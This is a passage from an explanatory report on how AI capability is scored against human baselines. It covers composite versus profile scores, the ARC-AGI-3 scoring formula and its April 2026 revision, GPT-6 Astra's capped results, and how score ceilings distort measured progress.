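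Whether a trade-off is acceptable depends on the use. For a law firm, for example, good arithmetic wouldn't make up for citing a case that doesn't exist.

The last condition is often the hardest to meet. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when the test supplies the relevant documents. Suppose also that lawyers catch 99% of the invented citations in memos from a research tool built on that model. Neither test measures whether the tool finds the right cases. If it misses an important case in 20% of requests, and the lawyers don't search for missing cases, a fifth of the final memos will be seriously wrong.

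Reynolds invented those figures, but companies have drawn similar unjustified conclusions. Some advertised their legal research tools as free of hallucinations (invented claims) because the tools searched trusted databases. Magesh and colleagues later found hallucinations in more than 17% of answers from tools made by two leading companies.

A total can still be a good summary if a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. Reynolds cites a 2024 study by Ilić and Gignac that found a strong pattern of this kind across 591 models and 12 tests. The pattern may be weakening. In Krakauer's preliminary analysis of four benchmarks, a single underlying dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models in 2023 and 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. Four benchmarks are too few to confirm this, but a total that summarises one generation of models well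 may summarise the next less well.

### What a stable average can hide

An average can also stay the same while individual scores change. Reynolds illustrates this with 100 test questions that a model answers twice, the second time under altered conditions. In one case, no score changes. In another, scores rise by 0.20 on 50 questions and fall by 0.20 on the other 50. The average change is zero in both cases, but someone who needs consistent answers could rely on the model only in the first.

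In a third case, no score changes, but the model does very badly on the same ten questions both times. Even detailed measures of change can't reveal this problem. Reynolds tested this in a simulation with known answers. The estimated deterioration on the questions with the worst changes was only 0.001, while the expected loss on the riskiest tenth was 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two measures can therefore differ greatly, but the simulation doesn't show how often they do.

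Some evidence supports the second case. Zhang and colleagues added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores with and without it. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median change in the average score was 0.7 percentage points, but the median change on individual questions was 6.8 points. Many of the gains and losses on individual questions cancelled out in the average. The combinations share models and questions, so the 32 results are not independent.

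The missing detail can matter a great deal to a later user. Reynolds imagines a law firm that wants to use an AI tool for two kinds of employment request and will accept errors in up to 3% of memos after a lawyer's review:

| Type of request | Memos with serious errors after review | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a termination clause is enforceable | 1 of 200 | 0.5% |
| How much notice an employee should get | 18 of 200 | 9.0% |
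| Both together | 19 of 400 | 4.75% |

The combined rate would lead the firm to reject the tool for both purposes, even though it meets the standard for termination clauses. If nine out of ten requests concerned termination clauses, the combined error rate would be 1.35%, and the firm might make the opposite mistake of approving the tool for notice periods as well.

A profile with one score for law would hide this difference too. Reynolds therefore wants developers to keep the results for individual questions, or let independent auditors examine them when they are too sensitive to publish. A developer can't foresee every distinction a law firm or hospital will need, so some evidence has to come from tests on their own work.

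### How well, and at how many things

*Levels of AGI*, which Meredith Ringel Morris and other Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how general it is. It has six levels of performance:

| Level | Standard |
|---|---|
| No AI | Ordinary software, such as a calculator |
| Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
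| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

The researchers also classify each system as narrow or general. A chess program that beats everyone is superhuman but narrow, and getting better at chess would not make it more general. They rated leading language models of the time as "emerging AGI". According to Aguilera Briones, "competent AGI" was the level that best matched earlier ideas of AGI, and the researchers thought no public system had reached it.

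As Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* notes, the 2023 paper doesn't specify which tasks to use, how many a system must pass to count as general, or how to establish the human skill levels. The number it must pass can change the result. Suppose a system reaches the expert level on 80 of 100 tasks but falls below the competent level on the other 20. It is an expert general system if 80% is enough, but not even a competent one if it has to pass every task.

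*Levels of AGI* separates exceptional skill from breadth, but it doesn't specify how far strengths can offset weaknesses. Any rule for this is a way of combining results. Requiring a system to reach a level on every task is the same as using its lowest score, and requiring it on at least half the tasks amounts to using the median.

### Comparing a system with the spread of human results

Google DeepMind's 2026 framework, by Burnell and colleagues, reports ten mental faculties separately. Eight are basic: perception, producing outputs, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, awareness of one's own thinking, and control of goal-directed behaviour. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

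Evaluators would first test a system on many tasks for each faculty, using private questions that it could not have seen in training. They would then give the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools, to a large, representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. Finally, they would calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms in each faculty.

Comparing each score with the distribution of human scores gives the results a common human reference, which raw test scores lack. It also shows whether a shortfall is unusual. A system that scores 10 points below the human average might still beat a third of people on a test where scores vary widely, but almost nobody on a test where people all do about equally well.

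Burnell and colleagues describe three possible patterns. A system below the human median in at least one faculty would probably struggle with some real work. A system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many situations. A system at the 99th percentile in all ten would match almost anyone in the sample at almost anything tested, though the researchers would want further checks before drawing conclusions.

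The middle standard is more demanding than it sounds, because few people are above the median at everything. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be above the median in all of them. People's abilities tend to be correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. A system could therefore do better overall than most people but still fail to meet this standard because of one weak faculty.

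A percentile also can't exceed 100%, even for a system that beats everyone in the sample. The standardised scores in the paper's illustrations can show results beyond the best person's.

Evaluators must also choose how to combine results within each faculty. Memory, for example, includes knowing facts, recalling particular events and remembering to do something later. A system might know more facts than anyone and still forget yesterday's conversation, so a single memory score could look respectable despite a serious gap. Burnell and colleagues suggest either combining the task results directly or using a statistical model that accounts for the difficulty of each question, and they want evaluators to report the uncertainty in every score.

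The paper's profiles describe hypothetical systems. The researchers found large gaps in the available tests, particularly for attention, learning, social cognition and awareness of one's own thinking. To help fill such gaps, Burnell and colleagues launched a public competition to design tests for five abilities.

### Letting the task set the weights

Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) produced profiles of real systems in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*. They then turned each profile into a separate score for each kind of work, weighted by what employees said the work required.

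Researchers collected 19,535 questions from 22 existing benchmarks. Two language models rated how much each question required various mental abilities, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers merged abilities that the same questions tended to require, which left eight dimensions. A statistical model then estimated each system's level on every dimension from which questions the system got right and wrong.

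The weights come from a survey of employees in six broad areas of work, which yielded 410 responses after quality checks. Respondents chose the five most important activities in their job from a list of 18, such as researching, coding and building rapport. For each activity, they picked the five abilities that mattered most and divided 100 points among those abilities.

The suitability score is a power mean of the system's ability levels, weighted by each ability's importance to the activity. Prunty and colleagues mainly used the geometric mean (p = 0), which makes the logarithm of the score a weighted average of the logarithms of the ability levels.

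In their results, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 4.25 for planning on the logarithmic scale, while Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.37. Flash scored slightly higher for integrating and controlling information, at 5.06 to Pro's 4.90. If an activity gave each of these dimensions 30% of the weight and the models were equal on everything else, Pro's suitability score would be about 1.7 times as high as Flash's. Flash could score higher only if the activity gave nearly 12 times as much weight to handling information as to planning.

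Pro ranked first and Flash second for all 18 activities, ahead of four other models from Google and OpenAI. In nearly every kind of work, employees gave high weights to much the same abilities, including planning, language and factual knowledge. The order of the weaker models changed somewhat for activities that depended more on social skills. GPT-4o mini, for example, did comparatively well at building rapport.

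A single overall score would therefore have been almost as good for choosing between these six models. This is evidence against the idea that users always need a profile, but the result may not apply widely. Several of the models were small or old, and the tests used mostly text, with little coverage of long projects or tool use. Prunty and colleagues think the differences between systems could be larger in those areas. Employees may also have overlooked abilities that people use without noticing, such as keeping track of objects they can't see.

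The scores were more useful for choosing which work to give to AI. At one company with 35 respondents, communicating and researching looked like the best opportunities. Problem solving and using computers were also important there, but many of the models were less suited to them.

Even these scores can't show whether a system is good enough for a job. The employees rated how important each ability was, not what level the work required. A system could score high on an activity while falling below the minimum level in an ability the activity requires. So the researchers recommend using the scores to decide what to try out, not to replace a trial.

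A simulation provides some evidence that the calculations work as intended. For 20 simulated systems with known abilities, the estimated suitability rankings had a correlation of 0.91 with the true ones. But the simulated systems followed the same assumptions as the statistical model, so the simulation did not test whether the scores predict success at work.

### Measuring how fast a system learns

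A profile still compares systems with people on a chosen list of abilities. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing human performance as the main reference with a measure of how quickly systems learn new tasks.

They argue that people seem general only because we judge generality by what people can do. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player in history, but ordinary computers play far better. They think this shows that people in general are bad at chess. A scale that treats human performance as the goal would give AI credit for copying a limited set of abilities, but not for doing useful things that no person can do.

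Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has objected that human brains are general because they could learn anything a computer can calculate, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have limited time and memory, and in practice can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

Their alternative is Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do and also learn useful tasks beyond human ability. They measure it by how fast a system learns new skills. The number of possible skills is unlimited, so they consider it futile to keep adding tests to a checklist.

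A profile could include speed of learning, which most scores don't measure. If two systems get the same result on a test today, the one that can learn an unfamiliar job in an afternoon is likely to be more useful next month. Speed of learning also isn't capped at human level.

The proposal still needs a standard for when a system has learned a task. Suppose one system reaches 80% accuracy on a new task within an hour and never improves further, while another reaches 50% in an hour and 95% after a day. The first learns faster if the target is 80%, but it never reaches a target of 90%. Goldfeder and colleagues define the goal as exceeding people, so the standard for many tasks would still be human performance.

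A fair test would also have to account for what each system already knew, because a model that had trained on thousands of similar puzzles might seem to learn a new one very quickly. The paper describes its definition of intelligence as closest to that of the researcher François Chollet, which allows for prior knowledge and experience. It reports no measurements and leaves open how to decide which tasks are useful. Combining learning speeds on many tasks into one number would require choosing weights for the tasks, as with any other composite score.

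### The reader still has to choose

People often need to decide whether AGI has arrived, and a profile doesn't answer that directly. Aguilera Briones points out that this decision can affect company valuations, regulations, research priorities and contract rights. A contract that depends on AGI needs a condition that a court can apply, and ten separate percentages don't supply one. Pei Wang, a computer scientist quoted by Scientific American, says it would be impossible to write a regulation that fits every definition of AGI.

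A threshold doesn't always require a total, though. A regulator concerned about cyberattacks could set a limit on hacking ability alone. The law firm in Reynolds's example sets a maximum error rate for each type of request and also rejects any use in which a citation to a nonexistent source gets past review. Rules like these still involve judgements about trade-offs. For example, requiring a system to match the median person in all ten faculties means no strength can make up for a weakness.

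Trends are harder to report with a profile than with one number. No set of weights could put GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, but the size of the improvement between them depends on how much each domain counts. When one system is better in some areas and worse in others, the weights can also determine which one ranks higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most suitable model for all 18 work activities, but it was slightly worse than Flash at handling information, so the profiles alone don't put it ahead of Flash for every possible use.

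When results are reported as a profile, the reader decides how much weight to give each score, not the evaluator. This helps when readers have different needs, because a hospital and a software company can use the same results in different ways. It can also make the weighting harder to check. Someone who forms an overall impression from a chart of ten scores is still weighting them, perhaps by paying most attention to the lowest or most surprising one. A published formula may use poor weights, but other people can see and criticise them.

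Prunty and colleagues leave the value of p to the user because their data can't determine it, but users can at least check whether their choice matters. When the researchers tried a range of values, nearly 12 of the 15 pairwise rankings stayed the same on average, and most of the changes were between models with similar profiles. Pro lost first place for only one activity, administration, and only at the setting that let strengths offset weaknesses the most.

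## Where the human level and the cap are set

Changing the human baseline can turn a high score into a low one, as with the Atari world records. When scores are capped, the baseline usually also determines the score above which a system gets no more credit.

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar games that GPT-6 Astra nearly completed, is a useful case because its developer, ARC Prize, changed both the baseline and the cap within weeks of the launch in March 2026. It also published detailed records of how people played. Before the launch, the organisation hoped that the scoring would allow the first formal comparison of how efficiently people and AI systems learn (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026).

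Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. On each turn, a player presses a key, undoes a move or selects a cell. Players get no instructions, so they have to work out the rules and the goal. The first level is an easy introduction, and later levels combine what a player has learned. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes 25 public games and 110 private ones, which are harder.

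### From actions to a score

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a person can, and as efficiently. It therefore counts the actions a system takes to finish a game it has never seen. It counts only turns that affect the game, so reasoning between turns does not add to the total, however long it takes.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* gives this formula for each level:

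level score = (baseline actions / AI actions)²

The baseline is the number of actions that a chosen human player needed. If the AI finishes the level in at least that many actions, its score is the square of the baseline divided by its own number of actions. With a baseline of 10, the AI scores 100% if it takes 10 actions, 25% if it takes 20, and 1% if it takes 100. Without the squaring, a system that needed twice as many actions as the person would get half the credit, which ARC Prize considers too generous to systems that try moves almost blindly. A level that the AI doesn't finish scores zero.

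A cap then limits the score for each level. The game score is the average of the level scores, weighted by level number, so in a five-level game the first level counts for 1/15 and the last for 5/15. The game score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the AI finished. An AI that finishes only the first four of five levels can score at most 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays. The final score is the average of all the game scores.

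Scoring each level separately keeps long levels from dominating a game's score. In one public game, level 6 takes about 50 actions and level 1 takes fewer than five. If ARC Prize counted actions over the whole game, playing level 6 slightly less efficiently could add as many actions as level 1 takes.

Squaring the ratio makes some kind of cap almost unavoidable. Suppose people need 20 actions for a level and an AI finds a loophole that takes two. The ratio is 10, which squares to 100, so the level score is 10,000%. If this were the last of five levels, it would add more than 3,300% to the game score.

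### The launch rules

At launch, the baseline for each level was the second-best result among ten first-time players, and the cap was 100%. ARC Prize chose the second-best result to exclude an unusually good one while still setting a demanding standard.

That standard was well above typical human play. Suppose eight people finish a level, in 16, 20, 24, 27, 30, 34, 40 and 60 actions, and an AI finishes it in 24:

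| Baseline | Human actions | AI's level score, before any cap |
|---|---|---|
| Best player | 16 | 44% |
| Second-best player (launch rule) | 20 | 69% |
| Median player (current rule) | 30 | 156% |

The AI did as well as the third-best of the eight people and better than five of them, but under the launch rule it would have scored only 69%. Many readers would take that to mean it performed worse than people.

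The summary at the start of *ARC-AGI-3* says that people can solve 100% of the games, while leading AI systems scored below 1%. This comparison can mislead because the two figures are on different scales, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* cautioned at the time. The human figure means that at least two people finished each game, no matter how many actions they took, while the AI score also depends on efficiency. The best model at launch, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.37%.

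François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, defended the scoring on Hacker News, a discussion site. He pointed out that the testers were ordinary people, many of them unemployed or underemployed, whereas many AI benchmarks use people with PhDs. He also said the formula was adapted from a standard measure in robot navigation, which rewards a robot for reaching its target by a short route.

His first point addresses the worry that ARC Prize had recruited unusually able people, but the second-best of ten players is still not typical. If results follow a bell curve, that player will on average be about one standard deviation above the mean, ahead of roughly five people in six.

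### The revision of April 2026

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the baseline for each level to the median player's result and raised the cap to 115%, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026). ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons.

The first was luck. On at least one level, players had to guess early on, and a wrong guess ruled out finishing in the fewest possible actions. If the baseline came from someone who guessed correctly, an equally good player who guessed wrong would lose a lot of credit.

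The second was that a player could beat the baseline easily on every level but one and still score less than 100%. For example, a player might use half the baseline number of actions on levels 1 to 4 of a five-level game and 25% more than the baseline on level 5. The ratio is 2 on each of the first four levels, which gives 400% when squared, and 0.8 on level 5, which gives 64%.

| Cap per level | Score on levels 1 to 4 | Score on level 5 | Weighted average |
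|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 64% | 88% |
| 115% | 115% | 64% | 98% |
| None | 400% | 64% | 288% |

With the new cap, for example, the average is (10 × 1.15 + 5 × 0.64) / 15, or 0.98. The player gets a little credit for being ahead on the first four levels, but not enough to make up for the weaker result on the last.

The higher cap therefore allows strengths to offset weaknesses within a game, to a limited extent. The amount depends on where the weakness is. If a player reaches the 115% cap on the other four levels, the formula allows this many actions on the remaining one before the game score drops below 100%:

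| Weak level | Most actions allowed, relative to the baseline |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | No limit, if the player finishes |
| Level 2 | 6.3 times |
| Level 3 | 1.6 times |
| Level 4 | 1.3 times |
| Level 5 | 1.2 times |

A good result in one game can't make up for a bad one in another, because each game's score stops at 100%. To score 100% overall, a system has to finish every level of every game.

Under the new cap, a system could be slightly less efficient than the median player on the last level of every game and still score 100%. ARC Prize writes that a score of 100% means the AI matched or beat the median player's efficiency on every level, but that was strictly true only under the old cap of 100%.

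ARC Prize estimated that the two changes together raised scores by about half a percentage point. The effect on a more capable system could be much larger. In the example with eight players, an AI that took 30 actions would have scored 44% at launch and would score 100% now.

### Who the median player is

The median player in these rules is the median among people who finished the level. Many players did not finish the hard levels, so the baseline for those levels comes from a select group.

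ARC Prize's records of the public games list 342 plays, and players finished the game in 145 of them (42%). All ten people who tried the game r11l finished it, but only two of the 12 who tried sp80 did. Seven of those 12 finished at most two of sp80's six levels. Someone who finishes only two levels can score at most 3/21 (14%) on that game, even with perfect efficiency.

A score of 100% on ARC-AGI-3 is therefore well above what a randomly chosen participant would get. The gap is probably larger on the private games, because people also find those harder.

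But people who left a game unfinished might have been able to solve it. Participants received about $130 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they solved, so they could earn more by abandoning a difficult game for an easier one. They had about 20 minutes per game, and half of the failed attempts that ended sooner lasted less than five minutes. Treating every unfinished game as one the person couldn't solve would understate what people can do. Using only the people who finished avoids this, but it also leaves out those who couldn't solve the game.

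The revised rule also sets a different standard on easy and hard levels, because the baseline is the middle result among only the people who finish. When an even number finish, ARC Prize takes the less efficient of the two middle results. All ten players finished the last level of r11l, so the baseline there is the sixth-best result. Only two of 12 players finished the last level of sp80, so the baseline there is the second-best result.

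When a game has only two or three finishers, the median rule and the launch rule choose the same person. This was the case for five of the 25 public games, so the revision did not change the baseline on their final levels, which have the greatest weight.

People were also paid for solving games, not for saving actions. The instructions, which were the same for people and AI systems, were to win and didn't mention efficiency. People might have taken fewer actions if they had known the number mattered. The baseline measures how many they took when they were just trying to finish. That is a reasonable standard for ordinary play, but it may be well above the fewest they could have managed.

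### GPT-6 Astra above the baseline

By September 2026, the limit on credit above human level had begun to matter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game and controls what the model can remember between turns. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories, using features OpenAI designed for its models.

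| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The scores span 45 percentage points with the Standard harness but only about three with the Provider Adapter, even though the model's reasoning setting ranged from off to maximum. With the adapter, the score has almost no room left to show a difference between settings.

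At the maximum setting with the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. By this measure it was well ahead of people, although its score of 98.6% could be read as meaning it had almost caught up with them.

A system reaches the 115% cap on a level by using only 7% fewer actions than the baseline, because (1/0.93)² is about 1.16. A system that did this on every level would score 100%, more than Astra's 98.6%, even though it would take nearly twice as many actions as Astra on a typical level.

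The same limit affects comparisons between settings. Astra scored 1.3 points more with high effort than with maximum effort because it lost less credit on weak or unfinished levels, but it did not necessarily take fewer actions overall.

An uncapped score would not measure the lead well either. A system that used 51.7% fewer actions on every level would score 429%, despite being only about twice as efficient as the baseline. Squaring was meant to separate slightly inefficient systems from very inefficient ones, but above human level it inflates the score.

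ARC Prize dealt with this by publishing the action counts separately. *VISTA* (2026), which introduces a visual harness for such games, also reports the total number of actions on the public games, because runs with the same score can differ in efficiency.

Before launch, ARC Prize expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even in games they could solve. It found instead that the leading models either failed to understand a game or, once they understood it, usually played about as efficiently as people. If that continues, models will differ mostly in how many levels they finish, and a cap on efficiency will hide less than Astra's result suggests.

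Scoring by actions rather than cost also favours Astra. The maximum-effort run with the Provider Adapter cost $17,332 for 55 private games, or about $315 per game. ARC Prize paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. A score based on cost would put Astra far behind people, though ARC Prize notes that most of the payment was for participants' time and willingness to take part.

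### What the harness allows a model to remember

Astra's best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize changed the harness, while the human baseline stayed the same. A similar difference had caused a dispute in July 2026 over GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model.

The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Sol scored 7.8% in ARC Prize's official test, which discarded its reasoning after every action. OpenAI got 38.3% by keeping the reasoning and summarising old material instead of cutting it off. Claude Opus 5 had scored lower, at 30.2%.

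OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the game cd82 as an example. No leading model on the official leaderboard had finished more than the first level, but Sol solved all six with the new settings. Eight of the 11 people ARC Prize tested on the game finished it. The title describes a threefold increase, but 38.3% is nearly five times 7.8%, so the two scores may not come from the same set of games.

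People remember why they made their last move, so a harness that discards a model's earlier reasoning puts it under a handicap that the human players did not have. By this argument, the Provider Adapter gives the fairer comparison with people.

However, ARC Prize had good reasons for caution. At launch, it excluded all harnesses from its official leaderboard so that people's knowledge of the games would not raise a model's score. Researchers at Duke University had built a harness while working with three public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The harness seems to have supplied a strategy that suited some games rather than making the model better at learning new ones.

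In his response to OpenAI, Chollet said he would not allow software made for the benchmark but would allow general settings that any customer can use. He accepted that companies would use different settings, provided that they reported them along with the cost. ARC Prize now publishes results for both the Standard harness, which lets readers compare models from different companies under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter, which shows what a model can do with the features designed for it.

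In a third arrangement, Astra could write and run its own programs, and it built maze solvers and other tools for particular games. ARC Prize treats those results as the combined performance of the model and its tools. The human participants had neither programming tools nor a notepad, so their results are not a suitable baseline for that test.

### The human score of 100% on ARC-AGI-2

The human score of 100% listed for ARC-AGI-2, the earlier set of visual puzzles, also describes what a group of people could do. More than 400 people took part in the testing, and each puzzle was solved by at least two of them within two attempts. The average person scored 60%, according to the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*.

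Both figures can be correct. Suppose nine people try a puzzle and each independently has a 60% chance of solving it. The chance that at least two succeed is 99.6%, so the group score can be close to 100% even though each person fails two puzzles in five. Adding more people would raise the group's chance further without making anyone better at the puzzles.

The 100% also follows from how ARC Prize chose the puzzles. ARC Prize guarantees that people can solve every puzzle in the set, which excludes any that nobody can solve. The 100% is useful evidence that people can solve these puzzles, but it doesn't measure how well a person would do on puzzles chosen without that guarantee.

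The choice between the two figures can determine whether a model appears to reach human level. With a floor of zero, the 90.4% reported in ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) gives a normalised score of 1.51 against the average person and 0.90 against the group. A cap at human level would reduce the first score to 1, which is full credit, and leave the second unchanged.

The post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* argues that AI had already overtaken people before Opus 5. It cites OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which scored 52.9% at $1.90 per task, while people received $5 per task plus a fee for turning up. It also raises the question of why people did so badly on some puzzles, where only two to five of nine participants found the intended solution.

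A low success rate might mean that a puzzle is hard, that it has more than one reasonable answer, or that some people didn't try very hard. An average over participants counts all three as human limitations. The post first complained that ARC Prize had not released the data, but a later correction links to it, so other researchers can look at the individual results.

The group figure shows whether the puzzles are within human ability. The individual average is better for comparing people with one AI system, because the system has to solve all the puzzles itself. A fair comparison with the group would combine several AI systems in the same way, counting a puzzle as solved if at least two of them solved it.

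### How researchers obtain human results

Language benchmarks had similar problems well before ARC-AGI-3. *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (Tedeschi, Bos and colleagues, 2023) examined human results for SuperGLUE and SQuAD, two language-understanding benchmarks on which systems appeared to outperform people.

They found that researchers had often tested systems on a full set of questions but people on only a small sample. If people answer 90 out of a sample of 100 questions correctly, the margin of error is about six percentage points in either direction, so a system that scores 93% on the full set hasn't clearly beaten them.

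Tedeschi and colleagues also criticised the lack of detail in some benchmark papers about the people who took part, including their pay and instructions. Both can change a result as much as a difference in ability can. For example, someone paid a few cents per answer has little reason to reread a difficult passage.

Some answers in the answer key were also wrong. A careful person loses a mark for answering such a question correctly, while a system trained on similar data may have learned the same mistake and gain a mark for repeating it. A system can therefore score above people partly because it is better at predicting errors in the answer key.

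ARC-AGI-3 avoids several of these problems. A computer checks whether a player has finished a level, so nobody has to write an answer key. People and models receive the same instructions, and ARC Prize describes who took part and how much it paid them. But ARC Prize released the step-by-step human records only for the 25 public games, and official scores come from private ones. Outsiders can therefore check the method on the public games but can't recalculate the baselines behind Astra's score.

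### Average adult, expert or best human

An average-adult baseline shows whether a system can do what most people can do. It works well for everyday abilities, such as understanding a conversation or finding the way around a building, but badly for skills that most people never learn. The average adult can't translate Hungarian or read an X-ray, so a system could pass the baseline for reading X-rays and still be useless to a hospital.

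An expert baseline is more informative for judging whether a system could do a professional's work, but researchers then have to decide who counts as an expert. A newly qualified doctor and a specialist with 20 years' experience might both count, and they could score very differently. The ARC-AGI-3 games had no experts to recruit, because every participant was playing for the first time. Letting people practise would have produced experts, but the benchmark would no longer have measured how efficiently they learned.

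The best human result is the natural standard for calling a system superhuman, but it depends on how many people the researchers test. If abilities follow a bell curve, the best of ten people will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of a thousand about 3.2. The expected median doesn't change with the size of the group. The best result can also come from luck or unusual conditions, as with Atari record holders who played for many hours.

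These choices affect how long a capped score remains useful. Suppose that on some test the average adult scores 40%, an expert 70% and the best person 95%. One system scores 60% and another 90%. With a floor of zero and a cap at each baseline, their normalised scores are:

| Baseline and cap | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| Average adult | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Expert | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| Best person | 0.63 | 0.95 |

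Only the highest baseline leaves room for both systems to improve, but it could make the first one look weak to readers who don't know it beat most people. Reporting its percentile as well would make clear that it did.

ARC Prize also calculated two standards above its human baseline. The first combines the fewest actions anyone took on each level, so it may draw on several people's results for one game, and it describes a better player than any individual in the study. The second estimates the fewest actions possible for someone who already understands the game. A first-time player needs some actions to discover the rules, so using this estimate as the baseline would penalise even the most efficient learner for exploring.

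Researchers could keep 100% as the median player's performance and set the cap much higher, especially if they stopped squaring the ratio above human level. Without that squaring, the player who halved the number of actions on four levels and used 25% more on the fifth would have an uncapped score of 155% instead of 288%. A system that halved the number of actions on every level would score 200%. A cap of 300% per level would measure that lead in full and still limit the score from using the loophole to finish a 20-action level in two actions.

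## How ceilings change the measured speed of progress

Capping scores at human level affects trends as well as rankings. A capped score can level off while the system keeps improving at the same rate.

Three kinds of ceiling can change the measured speed of progress. Evaluators may set a cap, as ARC Prize did when it limited credit on each level to 115%. A test has a highest possible mark, usually 100%. Faulty questions can keep scores below that mark, because systems lose points for correct answers.

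Each kind of ceiling needs a different remedy. Anyone with the original results can remove a cap added in scoring and recalculate the scores. Measuring progress beyond a test's maximum score requires harder questions. If faulty questions limit the scores, someone has to find and correct them, which can take months.

### Constant progress in five domains

Suppose a system starts at 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 of human level in five domains and gains 0.2 a year in each:

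| Year | Scores in the five domains | Uncapped mean | Capped mean | Yearly rise in capped mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.60 | |
| 1 | 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 3 | 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0, 0.8 | 1.20 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.8, 1.6, 1.4, 1.2, 1.0 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The uncapped mean rises by 0.20 every year. The capped mean rises by a smaller amount each year because another domain reaches human level and stops contributing. Someone who saw only the capped mean would think progress had slowed to a quarter of its earlier rate.

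The average shortfall from human level does shrink by less each year, but the capped mean is a poor basis for forecasting when the system will reach human level in every domain. A straight line through the first two capped means would reach 1.00 after two and a half years, whereas the system takes four. That date depends entirely on the weakest domain, which starts 0.8 below human level and gains 0.2 a year.

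A cap can also hide an acceleration. If the score in the strongest domain doubled every year and the other four did not change, the uncapped mean would rise from 0.60 to 3.60 in four years, while the capped mean would stay at 0.60.

When the capped mean in the table reaches 1.00, the system has only just matched people in its weakest domain but scores 1.8 in its strongest. AI Impacts (2014), a research project on the future of AI, published a figure showing how the first human-level AI might surpass people in many ways. If "human-level" means at least as good as a person at every mental skill, the first machine to qualify will in practice be much better than people at many of them.

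The size of the lead depends on how uneven the system was at the start. If all domains improve at the same rate, then when the weakest reaches human level, the strongest is ahead of people by the original gap between the two, here 0.8. If the strongest domain improved twice as fast as the others, it would score 2.6 at that point.

AI Impacts considered a looser definition, under which a human-level machine is competitive with a person overall, though it is superhuman at some things and lacks some human skills. But companies already pay more for some machines than for a worker, so a microscope might count as superhuman under this definition. AI Impacts kept the stricter definition, but warned that predictions about human-level AI could come true before any system met it. In the table, the system's capped mean is only 0.88 when it is already above human level in two domains and equal to it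 in a third.

### The highest mark on a test

A percentage score can produce a similar slowdown even if nobody sets a cap. On the S-shaped curve behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, with a slope of 1, equal steps in ability take a system from 50% to 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15, 7 and 3, although each step multiplies the odds of success by 2.7.

The lower half of the curve has the opposite effect. Equal steps in ability give scores of 2%, 5%, 12%, 27% and 50%, which looks like acceleration. Two people could therefore follow the same models over the same years and disagree about whether progress was speeding up, if one used a new, hard test and the other an old, easy one.

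Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied how often benchmarks become saturated, meaning that their results no longer reliably separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score the benchmark seems to allow. Of the 60 text-based benchmarks they studied, 29 were saturated. Older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated, and those curated by experts were less likely to be. Keeping the test questions private made little difference.

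Saturation is different from reaching human level. Models can all score above people and still differ clearly from one another, so the test remains useful. Models can also bunch together at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation. They note that a new kind of model has ended stagnation before, and this may happen again.

Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and fifth-best models with the uncertainty in that gap:

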